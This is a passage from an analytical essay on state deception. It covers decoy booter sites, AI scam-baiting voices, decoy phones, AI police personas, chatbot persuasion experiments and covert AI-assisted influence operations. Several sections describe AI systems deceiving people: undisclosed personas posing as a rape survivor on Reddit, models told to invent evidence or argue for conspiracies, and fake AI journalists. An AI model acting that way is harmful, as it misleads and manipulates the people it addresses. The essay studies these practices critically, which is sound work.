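Governments also run decoys outside their own networks. On 24 March 2023, the National Crime Agency's *NCA infiltrates cyber crime market with disguised DDoS sites* (2023) announced that British officers had been running fake "booter" websites. Real booters sell distributed denial of service (DDoS) attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic until it goes offline, and people with little technical skill can order one in minutes. Several thousand people had visited the fake sites. Anyone who registered got no attack, and investigators collected their details. The police would contact and warn those in Britain, and pass on information about the others to foreign forces.

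The agency exposed one site and refused to say how many others it had. It said customers "can't be sure who is actually behind them". This applies the threshold argument to customers, since nervous ones who don't know the number of decoys can guess high. Krebs on Security (2023) described one of the aims as making people looking for such services more paranoid.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), by Anh Vu and colleagues at Cambridge and other universities, examined how that market responded to two waves of international seizures, in December 2022 and May 2023, and to the use of fake sites. About half the sites seized in the first wave returned, after a median of one day, but they lost 80 to 90 percent of their visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent, for about six weeks at most. The second wave had little effect on attacks. Discussions on underground forums suggested that customers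 felt less safe and that some operators had left the business. The fake sites and the seizures overlapped, so nobody can say how much of this was due to the deception.

An earlier study, *Booting the Booters* (2019) by Ben Collier and colleagues, found an honest method that may also have worked. For about six months from December 2017, the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling British users who looked for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during that period, while attacks on American targets continued to rise. Other differences between the two countries may explain this, but the comparison suggests that an agency should try a signed warning before, or at least alongside, a fake shop.

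Scam-baiting applies the same idea to telephone fraud. In November 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced "Daisy", an AI voice that sounds like a chatty elderly woman. O2 got Daisy's number onto lists of easy targets that fraudsters use, and the bot talked to them about its supposed family and knitting. The company said it had kept some of them on the line for 40 minutes. Apate, a company that grew out of research at Macquarie University in Sydney, runs many such voices, and its calls averaged about five minutes in early trials. Its bots also collect the fraudsters' scripts and payment details, which banks can use to block transfers. A grant from the US National Science Foundation supports AI chatbot "investigators" that would infiltrate fraud networks and map them.

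Daisy meets the conditions for an acceptable decoy unusually well. The fraudster rings her, nobody else hears the conversation, and O2 advertised her from the first day. But call length measures how much of the fraudsters' effort she wastes, not how much money she saves. The fraudsters also lose less if they use AI voices themselves, because the call is then between two machines and uses only computing power.

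Some scam callers are forced to do the work. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminal gangs were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams. A captive worker still threatens the pensioner he calls, so on Fabre's reasoning Daisy may deceive him. But if Daisy makes him miss his quota, his captors may punish him.

### Decoy phones

In September 2026 the Pentagon asked small businesses for a device that would give off the signals of several phones, each with its own AI "persona", according to Military Times' *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated personalities for decoy cellphones* (2026). This sounds much closer to an influence operation. Each device would have at least two personas and eventually four or more, weigh under two pounds and run for up to 36 hours. Some would be the size of a Wi-Fi router and others the size of a puck.

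The personas in the request are patterns of phone signals that look like someone's daily routine, not invented people who send messages. Phones constantly reveal their location and identity, and an adversary who collects this "digital exhaust" can find a base or notice that a unit is preparing for a mission. The Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* reported that a 2024 Pentagon review had found military-issued phones still vulnerable. The decoys would give the adversary's software false routines to follow. Japan used the same basic trick in 1941, when it sent decoy radio signals to persuade American analysts that its fleet was at home while it was sailing to Pearl Harbor.

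The US Air Force's *AI/ML-Generated Decoy Networks* (2025) had asked for something similar for computers, namely software that generates fake networks to fool state-backed hackers. Both requests target whoever is doing the spying, unlike the Special Operations Command wish lists, which included tools to influence foreign populations.

A decoy phone can still endanger bystanders. If it makes an apartment block look like a headquarters, an enemy may bomb the block. Commanders' duty to take constant care to spare civilians should limit where soldiers put these devices. Representative Pat Harrigan has proposed legislation that would reduce the need for such deception by stopping technology companies from selling data about government employees' movements.

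### Police personas and the problem of who counts as an attacker

The position depends on identifying attackers reliably. In 2025, 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* showed how easily officials can stretch the category. Massive Blue, a New York company, sells police departments a product called Overwatch, which uses AI personas to talk to people on social media and by text message. Departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. Its intended targets included "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists as well as suspected drug and human traffickers.

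Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* (2025) describes two of the personas. "Jason" is a shy bilingual teenager who likes anime and hiking. "Heidi" is a lonely, outspoken, divorced 36-year-old activist. A predator might plausibly approach Jason, but Heidi seems more likely to attract other activists, and a student who tells her about a demonstration is not an attacker.

A honeypot server identifies suspects by their conduct, because nobody needs the server and only someone who goes looking will find it. Overwatch can start instead from an officer's idea of who is suspicious. That makes its personas closer to the fake fact-checker in Bangui than to a honeypot, although *AI Honeypots*, in Criminal Legal News, calls them honeypots. A police department could use the software either way, having the persona Jason wait silently for strangers to contact him or having the persona Heidi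 join campus groups.

American law restrains undercover police partly through the defence of entrapment. In federal court, the defence applies when the government induced the crime and the defendant was not already predisposed to commit it. Merely offering an opportunity doesn't count as inducement. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents wrote to a Nebraska farmer for 26 months in the name of invented organisations and a fictitious pen friend before he ordered child pornography. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he was disposed to buy it before the government approached him. Courts in some states, including California, ask instead whether the police behaved in a way likely to push a normally law-abiding person into the crime. English law has no such defence, but since *R v Looseley* (2001) judges can stop a prosecution if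 the police did more than offer an ordinary opportunity.

A fake booter should pass any of these tests, since the customer finds the site, registers and tries to order an attack. A persona that befriends someone over weeks is more likely to fail them. Sending letters for twenty-six months took some effort in the 1980s, but an AI persona could write to thousands of people at once for just as long.

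Entrapment rules help only people whom prosecutors charge. As of summer 2024, 404 Media found, Overwatch had led to no known arrests. The sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, had made none after spending nearly half a million dollars over six months, according to Criminal Legal News. Without an arrest, no judge looks at the conversations. A protester who suspects police are watching may also struggle to sue. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court turned away people who said Army surveillance discouraged their political activity, because they could not show a more specific harm. Police departments have kept buying these tools, and Here & Now's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* reported in August 2026 that a company was offering AI personas to departments across the country.

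Massive Blue's co-founder Mike McGraw declined to explain how the program works or who uses it. The Blaze's *New AI policing program could entrap innocent Americans* quotes his reply to 404 Media that disclosure would jeopardise investigations and put victims' lives "in further danger". This is a fair reason to keep a particular persona secret, but a weak one for keeping the policy secret. A sheriff could follow the National Crime Agency, which announced its programme and described how it worked without revealing how many sites it had or how long they had been running.

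Defenders of the position can say that the protester persona breaks their rule and therefore doesn't count against it. I think that is only partly right, because a rule that officials apply in secret, to people they have chosen themselves, works only if the officials apply it well. So the rule needs to be narrower than "deceive attackers". The target should have to act first, by committing an attack or a crime, or taking a clear step towards one. The deception should reach nobody else. Someone outside the agency should check what happened to the people it caught, including those it never charged. The fake booters meet the first two conditions reasonably well, though a curious teenager or a researcher might register too, and a warning is about the right penalty for that mistake.

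Decoys can also unintentionally deceive an audience. Hackers targeted Emmanuel Macron's campaign during the 2017 French presidential election, and its digital director, Mounir Mahjoubi, said that his team had filled fake accounts with false documents to waste their time. Two days before the vote, someone published a large archive of the campaign's emails, which the campaign said mixed genuine documents with fakes. The decoys were meant for the hackers, but voters and reporters now had to work out which documents were real. The decoys also gave the campaign a way to disown anything embarrassing, even if it was genuine. A safer decoy would contain only dull material that could not mislead anyone if it leaked.

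The position is much less useful against propaganda itself, because trolls and ordinary readers use the same pages. The French accounts in the Central African Republic may have wanted to fool only Prigozhin's people, but everyone in those groups could read them. A government could still make one narrow use of it by setting up accounts that look like easy targets and waiting for an adversary's AI personas to approach them, as Daisy waits for a call. It would learn which messages the adversary was sending and to what sort of person. These accounts would have to stay silent in public, since even one comment in a group would deceive people who had attacked nobody.

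## Does deception persuade better than open messaging?

Unlike a decoy, which only has to waste an intruder's time, a fake persona has to change someone's mind. The best argument for using one is that some people stop listening once they see who is speaking. A young man drawn to a jihadist group will probably ignore advice from the US State Department, so anyone who wants to reach him may have to speak through someone he trusts or pretend to be that person.

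A government's signature can make people refuse to read a message, or make them discount what it says when they do read it. If r is the share of the intended audience that reads a message, and e is the average change of opinion among those readers, the average change across the whole audience is r × e. For example, if 10 percent of an audience reads a signed article and moves an average of 5 points towards its view, the audience as a whole moves half a point. A persona that doubled the readership, with the same effect on each reader, would double that to one point. Experiments usually measure e, because they pay people to read, whereas studies of real campaigns mostly measure something closer to r.

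### Signing a message to people who distrust the sender

The United States tried the open approach against the Islamic State (ISIS). In December 2013 a small State Department office, the Center for Strategic Counterterrorism Communications, started an English-language campaign called "Think Again Turn Away". Its staff posted under the department's name and argued with ISIS supporters on Twitter. Their best-known video, from 2014, was a sarcastic recruitment advertisement built from the group's own footage of killings. It drew more than 800,000 views and a lot of ridicule.

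Rita Katz, whose SITE Intelligence Group tracks jihadists online, argued in Time that September that the campaign was giving them a stage. When one jihadist brought up the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the department answered that American troops are punished for misconduct, so a government account was debating its own soldiers' crimes in front of the people it hoped to win over. In 2015, according to The Washington Post, a panel of outside experts doubted that the government should be doing this kind of overt messaging at all. The following year, the Obama administration replaced the office with the Global Engagement Center, which put more effort into supporting other people's messages.

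The campaign had faults besides its signature that could explain its failure. Its few staff faced ISIS supporters who ran at least 46,000 Twitter accounts in late 2014, according to J. M. Berger and Jonathon Morgan's *The ISIS Twitter Census* (2015). The staff also started public arguments with committed militants, the people least likely to change their minds. A fake persona with the same habits would probably have failed too. The reviewers judged the messages and the messenger, but they did not measure whether anyone who saw the posts became less likely to join ISIS.

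Experiments that keep the message fixed and change only its named source are more useful here. The oldest is *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), in which the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles under different names. They attributed an article on atomic submarines, for example, to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Students moved towards the article's view more than three times as often when they trusted the source. Four weeks later the gap had closed, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. Later researchers reproduced this delayed effect only under particular conditions, so a ministry shouldn't rely on it.

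A more recent test found that naming an unpopular source did not reduce persuasion, even at first. In *Questioning More* (2021), Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter showed Americans material from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The material raised support for the United States withdrawing from its role as a cooperative global leader by 10 to 20 percentage points, and the effect persisted when the researchers disclosed that the Russian government finances RT.

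This counts against the argument that distrusted governments have to hide their role. But Carter and Carter showed the material to people who had agreed to take part, so they measured e and not r. Someone in Bamako who blames France for his country's troubles may scroll past anything with a French flag on it, and a survey experiment of this type would not detect this.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

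Most research on AI persuasion has used openly artificial speakers, so it tests how persuasive an honest sender can be. The best-known example, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2024), reports an experiment that lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points. Participants, who knew they were talking to an AI, each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A version of GPT-4 then argued against that evidence, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. About a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the scale, meaning that they no longer thought the theory more likely true than false. A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true and one misleading.

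In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers changed the chatbot's instructions one at a time to find out why it worked. The effect survived most of the changes but disappeared when the chatbot had to argue without facts and evidence.

Esther Boissin and colleagues came closest to testing a false identity in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025). They had a model argue with 955 people and told some of them that they were talking to a human expert. Belief fell by about the same amount whether or not people were told this. The experiment did not test a government posing as a neighbour, though, and people may accept arguments more readily from an "AI tool" than from the "French army".

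In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others. They ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 language models to argue about 707 political issues. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a static message of about 200 words. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51 percent, and a better prompt by as much as 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. GoLaxy's sales pitch relies on this kind of tailoring, which may be the least valuable part of the technology.

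The most persuasive models filled their replies with checkable claims, and adding more claims made the replies less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined every technique that worked, the resulting model shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate.

The researchers also tested whether lying is more persuasive, by telling one model to invent evidence when useful. That model made more false claims than the one told only to use a lot of information, but it persuaded people no better. The second model's errors look like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. This is a serious problem with open AI messaging for a rule-bound actor, because an embassy chatbot tuned for persuasion could spread falsehoods under the embassy's name. The embassy would have to accept a less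 persuasive chatbot or pay people to check what it says.

Falsehood can persuade. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans, in which GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. A version without safety restrictions raised belief as effectively as it lowered it. Telling the model to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracies. So content deception helps a sender a lot when the sender's case is false. A government trying to correct a false rumour already has the better evidence, and these experiments give it no reason to add false claims.

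Other experiments tested whether chatbots can shift voters' preferences between candidates, a subject Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand discussed on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026). In the main study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. These participants also knew they were talking to an AI, and they too were persuaded less when the researchers stopped it from using facts.

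### Whether a label weakens the message

A government that uses AI openly has to say so, and officials may fear that the label will make the message less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how much the messages persuaded people.

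AI labels do more harm to news than to arguments. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi's *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024) found that the label made 4,976 Americans and Britons rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. The difference between news and arguments may be because people can judge an argument by its reasons but have to take a headline on trust. An official who uses AI to argue a case can probably label it without losing much persuasive force. An official who uses AI to report an event should expect the label to make some readers doubt the report, and would do better to have a named person vouch for it.

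People who make political content for a living have drawn a similar conclusion. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. The Indian creators were mostly trying to persuade people without fooling them. The technology reporter Nilesh Christopher told the researchers that campaigns had adopted deepfakes mainly for voter outreach and political memes. Creators often made their use of AI obvious, with watermarks or a cartoonish style, because that lowered the risk of lawsuits and embarrassment. They probably would not have kept doing this if they thought it made their messages ineffective. But the interviews record what creators believe about their audiences, and nobody measured whether the voters who saw this content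 changed their minds.

Defenders in Taiwan worried less about any single fake than about operators who made a view look more common than it was. AIPasta does this by rewording one message many times, so that it seems to come from many people. Saloni Dash and colleagues tested it on 1,200 Americans in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025), using messages from two real disinformation campaigns. The reworded versions made people think more of the public agreed with the false story, but exact copies did not. The researchers found little difference between the two on most other outcomes.

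Faking a crowd, which an honest sender cannot do, apparently changes what people think others believe. It is much less clear whether seeing the fake crowd for weeks also changes their own beliefs.

Only one well-known experiment has put undisclosed AI personas among real users who had not agreed to take part. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, posting more than 1,700 comments over several months up to early 2025. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. According to their draft, the accounts won people over three to six times as often as human commenters did. The researchers dropped plans to publish after the forum's moderators revealed the experiment and its users protested. The experiment had no comparison group of accounts labelled as AI, so the result may show only that a language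 model writes better arguments than the average Reddit user. The forum's members had also asked to hear opposing views, and an operator in Bangui would find few such readers.

### What covert accounts have achieved

The best field comparison of one democracy's hidden and declared messages comes from a set of accounts that Twitter and Meta removed in July and August 2022. The companies gave the data to outside researchers. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, reports that the accounts promoted pro-Western narratives in the Middle East and Central Asia through covert campaigns on eight platforms over almost five years. CyberScoop (2022) counted more than 150 Twitter accounts and dozens of Facebook and Instagram assets.

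The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19 percent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The data also included accounts that declared their connection to the US military. Lawfare explained that some of these were linked to an older Pentagon programme of foreign-language news sites. The two accounts with the most followers in Twitter's data had both declared their connection.

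This result is striking for anyone who assumes that an American label drives Middle Eastern readers away, but the comparison was not controlled. The declared accounts had spent years building an audience with professional staff and real news sites, while many of the covert ones were recent, spammy and badly made. Following an account also doesn't mean believing it, and some people follow an official account to argue with it. Some covert content did spread widely. The Record (2022) reproduced two videos from the covert network that had gone viral on Facebook. The data do show that hiding the sender did not attract readers by itself.

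The Pentagon seems to have learned to buy reach. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) describes how, in the years after the takedown, the Pentagon's online campaigns bought advertisements that reached millions of people and drew real reactions, including Community Notes and users' questions to Grok, X's chatbot. Buying advertisements does not require a false identity, since an embassy can buy the same ones in its own name.

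Adversaries' covert accounts have mostly done no better. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian operation known as Stop News, whose main X account had 172 followers and never got more than four retweets on a post. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that accounts run from China posed as Americans and took up worries about data centres that many real Americans shared, but still did not reach a wide audience.

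Graphika reached the same conclusion across seven operations that it and others had documented by November 2025. The operators used AI for much of their writing and persona-building. They produced more material faster, but it had poor grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and sometimes a stray prompt left in an article. One Russian operation, CopyCop, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. A pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, yet Graphika thought it had failed to gain organic engagement. Views are easy to inflate, but even if most of those were fake, somebody could reasonably call the network a success, so view counts do little to settle whether an operation succeeded.

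Better writing might fix some of this. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a separate study with a similar title, followed a Russia-linked site before and after its operators adopted AI. AI let them publish more, on a wider range of subjects, and participants in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the earlier ones. Both sets of articles hid their source, though, so measuring the effect of hiding it would have required a version signed by the Russian government.

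Studies of exposed accounts also share a bias, because investigators catch clumsy operations more easily and there are no figures for the ones that nobody catches. Platform companies can see who viewed what, so they can correct for part of this bias.

Meta gave outside academics such data for the 2020 US elections. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 networks that had hidden who was behind them. At least 37 million American adults saw their content on Facebook, about 15 percent of active users, and 3 million saw it on Instagram. Thirteen of the networks had political or strategic aims. The other 36 sought money and used politics to attract attention, and they reached more people.

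Three networks accounted for over 70 percent of everyone reached. The largest belonged to Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the conservative nonprofit Turning Point USA. Its accounts reached 1.3 million people directly and 13 million through ordinary users who reshared the posts. Eight of the networks reached fewer than 1,000 Facebook users each. Rally Forge's operators had advantages that a foreign ministry would lack. They lived in the country, knew its arguments and wrote for people who already leaned their way.

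Covert networks can get a large r, but Appel and colleagues were much more cautious about e. Among people in their survey sample who saw any of this content in the 41 days before the election, it made up 0.3 percent of the political content they viewed. Two of the moneymaking networks reached enough participants for further analysis. People who saw their posts were worse at telling true news from false, but most of that difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' prior characteristics. Some associations remained, and the researchers warned against drawing causal conclusions from either the associations or their absence. People who distrust the media and approve of Donald Trump were more likely both to click on these networks and to doubt the election, so the effect of the networks can't be separated from that of existing attitudes in these data.

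In an earlier study with a similar design, Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign and changes in attitudes or voting. Neither study rules out a small effect, which could matter in a close election, but they make a large effect hard to believe.

### The operations that broke out

Investigators compare operations with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 and both Anthropic and OpenAI now use. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. In Category Two it spreads to more communities or more platforms, but not both, and in Category Three it does both. In Category Four, outlets beyond social media have picked up the story, and in Category Five, prominent people have amplified it. A Category Six operation has led to a policy response or other concrete action, or has called for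 violence.

The scale measures how far a story travels, not how many people believe it, and a newspaper that reports a fake to debunk it can raise the rating. Even so, the cases that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 are the most informative set available, because the companies could see operators at work as well as what they posted.

| Operation | How it reached people | Category | Known response | Rated by |
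|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKM, a French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites and matching X accounts | 2 | Little engagement | Anthropic |
| Pro-Awami League fake news in Bangladesh | Videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | 3 | No sign of a wider audience | Anthropic |
| Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram and local outlets | 4 | Nobody has published listener figures | Anthropic |
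| Iranian fake journalists | About a dozen real news and opinion sites | 4 | Few comments or reactions | OpenAI |
| Russian front think tank in Latin America | Local staff, forged audio and real news outlets | 5 | Fact-checks, official denials and a European politician's reaction | OpenAI |

LKM is the clearest failure, because real readers mostly ignored its 8,913 articles. Writing was never what limited the operation. In the first few weeks, its most shared account was a news page about the Democratic Republic of Congo, but most of the fake personas following the network at that time were tied to that country.

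The Russian operations that Anthropic found already had audiences. One person in Bangui used Claude to write material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group created in 2017, and also got the content onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training scheme in exchange for airtime. The French accounts that tried to counter Russian propaganda in the same country had a group with 34 members. Elsewhere, staff and contractors used Claude to sub-edit text for Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT, and at least some of that text went out on air. Across all its cases, Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the content.

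This evidence doesn't clearly favor openness. RT is an open brand, but Radio Lengo Songo presented itself as a Central African station, and Sputnik Moldova's stories circulated among outlets so that they looked independently confirmed. The safer conclusion is that having a channel people already listen to matters more than how many articles or accounts an operator can generate. Democracies own channels like that. Voice of America and Radio Free Europe spent decades building theirs before the administration cut their funding.

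OpenAI's cases are the strongest evidence that deception persuades better than open messaging. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, gave an operation what the company regards as a high-impact rating for the first time. Most of its earlier cases had scored 1 or 2 (Johnson, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, 2026). The International Burke Institute, a Russia-linked think tank, had reached only the low end of Category Three (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*). It had claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied.

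The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists, who pitched long articles about the US-Iran war to small and medium-sized outlets. Editors published or syndicated almost 100 of them. Four of the invented writers placed at least 21 pieces in the Middle East Monitor, a British site, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to write convincingly enough for this a few years ago. The false names clearly helped get the articles published, since editors who took an article from a freelance analyst might well have refused it from Tehran. But many of the articles drew few comments or shares from readers.

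Ambassadors and ministers also publish signed articles in foreign newspapers, often in larger ones than these. Nobody has compared how many readers each kind of article reaches. A government thinking of inventing columnists should first find out what its real officials can get published.

The Russian operation, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, ran a front in Latin America named the Social Research Center under an invented director, Mia Clark. Its local researchers, who apparently did not know they worked for Russians, produced most of its original content. Meanwhile the operators spread a forged recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia they released another, in which a water company employee seemed to say the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny it.

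They also impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded some schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI took that reaction as evidence that this was its widest-reaching case so far.

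These forgeries had effects that an open message could not have had. No school would have staged the event at the Russian embassy's request. But a recording that frightens a city about its water supply, or a letter that tricks a school, works only because people act before they can check it. Such forgeries suit an actor who wants alarm and ill feeling, but would be of little use to a democracy trying to calm people or correct a rumour. Dark Clark also relied less on AI than its rating suggests. NPR reported that AI-made fakes were a minority of the work and that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their bosses.

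Those reports credited the operators with events they had nothing to do with. Thomas Rid's *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) uses leaked files to describe the same habit at a Moscow contractor, which presented Western exposure of its work as proof of success. A defence ministry that hired a firm to run personas would face the same problem, because the firm would be reporting on results it was paid to produce, and secrecy would keep outsiders from checking.

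### A test that would settle it

The chatbot experiments measure how well an open sender can persuade people who are already reading, and the Facebook data show how many people a hidden sender can reach. Nobody in either literature has sent the same message openly to one part of a distrustful audience and covertly to another, then followed both groups.

Researchers could test this by recruiting people who distrust the sending government, such as Malians who distrust France, and showing them a realistic feed over several weeks. One group would see posts correcting a false rumour under the French embassy's name. A second group would see identical posts from an invented local, and a third would see them from a real local journalist who disclosed French funding. A fourth group would see none of the posts. The researchers would record who stopped to read, which gives r, and ask everyone about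 the rumour a month later, which gives the effect on the whole group. At the end, they would tell the second group the truth about who was behind the posts and ask what it now thought of France and of local journalists.

Participants would have to agree beforehand that some profiles in the feed might be invented, which the Zurich researchers' subjects never did. The warning might make them warier than they are on Facebook, so the experiment could understate how persuasive the persona is. Researchers could estimate this bias by showing a separate group only genuine profiles, without the warning.

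A study would need roughly 1,570 people per group to detect a 5-percentage-point difference in a belief that about half of each group holds, with the usual settings of 80 percent power and a 5 percent significance level. If only one person in ten reads the posts, the difference across the whole group shrinks to half a point, and the study would need about 157,000 people per group. This is a large part of why field data on real campaigns so rarely show an effect, but it is not a good reason to assume that there is one.

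A ministry can learn something useful without the covert group. It can publish the same correction under its embassy's name in one set of towns and through an openly funded local newspaper in another, then count the readers in each. If the newspaper does far better, the ministry has found a way around the distrust without inventing a persona. If neither gets through, the proposal for a persona at least rests on evidence that the honest methods failed, which none of the proposals discussed so far can show.

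## What exposure does to credibility and legitimacy

A fake persona that reaches people who would scroll past an embassy's posts may still do more harm than good if someone finds out who ran it. Supporters of a flat ban on deception tend to assume that exposure would cause a large loss of trust, while supporters of using the tools abroad tend to leave that loss out of their arguments. Few people have measured it, and the best measurement comes from an operation in Pakistan that involved neither AI nor propaganda.

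### The fake vaccination drive

In 2010 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, and it wanted proof before anyone sent soldiers into Pakistan, a partner country. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive, hoping to collect DNA from children in the compound and compare it with DNA from bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. Afridi hired junior health workers who did not know the drive's real purpose. They began in a poor neighbourhood in March 2011 and moved to the suburb around the compound a few weeks later. It is still unclear whether they obtained a sample. American special forces killed bin Laden that May, and on 11 July the Guardian revealed the ruse.

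Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, asked whether parents then stopped vaccinating their children. Comparing vaccination rates before and after July 2011 could not answer this, because a bad harvest or a change in the health budget might also have lowered them. They used difference-in-differences, which takes the change where the news should have mattered most and subtracts the change where it should have mattered least. Suppose vaccination falls from 50 to 40 percent in a district of the first kind and from 50 to 48 percent in one of the second. The method assumes that the first district would have fallen 2 points anyway and attributes the remaining 8 points to the news.

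The researchers expected the news to matter most in districts where more people had voted in 2008 for a coalition of Islamist parties with close ties to the Pakistani Taliban. They used children's dates of birth to determine who was exposed. Most Pakistani parents who vaccinate against polio do so in the child's first three months. Children born after July 2011 spent that whole period after the news broke, while those born in 2010 had already passed it. The sample had 18,795 children under two, and a child counted as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the vaccination recorded on a card. Before the revelation, vaccination rates had moved in parallel in districts with higher and lower support for the coalition, which supports the method's main assumption that they would have continued to do so without the news.

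In districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 percent relative to districts at the 10th percentile. The abstract of an earlier working paper, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), reports a decline of 12 to 20 percent for each additional standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of Islamist support. For polio, that decline was 5.8 percentage points from an average of 42 percent, or about 14 percent. The percentile figures are about twice as large because they compare districts roughly two standard deviations apart.

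Neither range describes Pakistan as a whole. Vaccination hardly changed in the districts with little Islamist support. The method would also miss any loss of trust that affected every district equally.

The Taliban did much of the damage. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann date the Taliban's campaign against vaccines to the early 2000s, long before the ruse. The Guardian's story gave the Taliban a true example to cite. A Taliban edict of June 2012 warned that "polio agents could also be spies" and cited Afridi. Mainstream Pakistani media had covered the ruse thoroughly, yet vaccination fell most where many people got their news from religious leaders or by word of mouth. The drop was also about 3 points larger for girls, which fits a rumour that the vaccines were meant to sterilise them. The data on where people got their news come from 2013, so the scandal may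 have affected the answers.

The study therefore measures the combined effect of the exposure and the Taliban's use of it. An exposed operation might do much less damage in a country where no adversary was ready to exploit it. But governments usually propose fake personas for places where an adversary is already running propaganda, so they should expect the same kind of amplification.

The ruse harmed people who had no part in it. Districts with one standard deviation more Islamist support had about 0.8 more polio cases, roughly double the average. Parents in the affected districts also became less likely to take sick children to a formal doctor. The effect was smaller for children born after mid-2012, perhaps because vaccinators had begun to carry religious leaders' endorsements on their phones. After the deans of twelve American public health schools protested, the White House announced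 that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover. The promise did not apply to the Pentagon, which later used fake accounts to disparage a Chinese vaccine in the Philippines.

Exposing a synthetic persona would probably frighten people less than exposing a person who had visited their children. It can still do similar harm if the persona posed as a doctor or aid worker, because real doctors and aid workers need people's trust. Exposing an invented football fan would do much less harm.

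### Two programmes that lost their cover

In 2007 the British government created the Research, Information and Communications Unit (RICU) inside the Home Office, its interior ministry. According to Middle East Eye, RICU was modelled on a secret anti-communist unit that Britain set up in 1948. By 2016, much of RICU's counter-messaging was aimed at young British Muslims whom the Islamic State might recruit.

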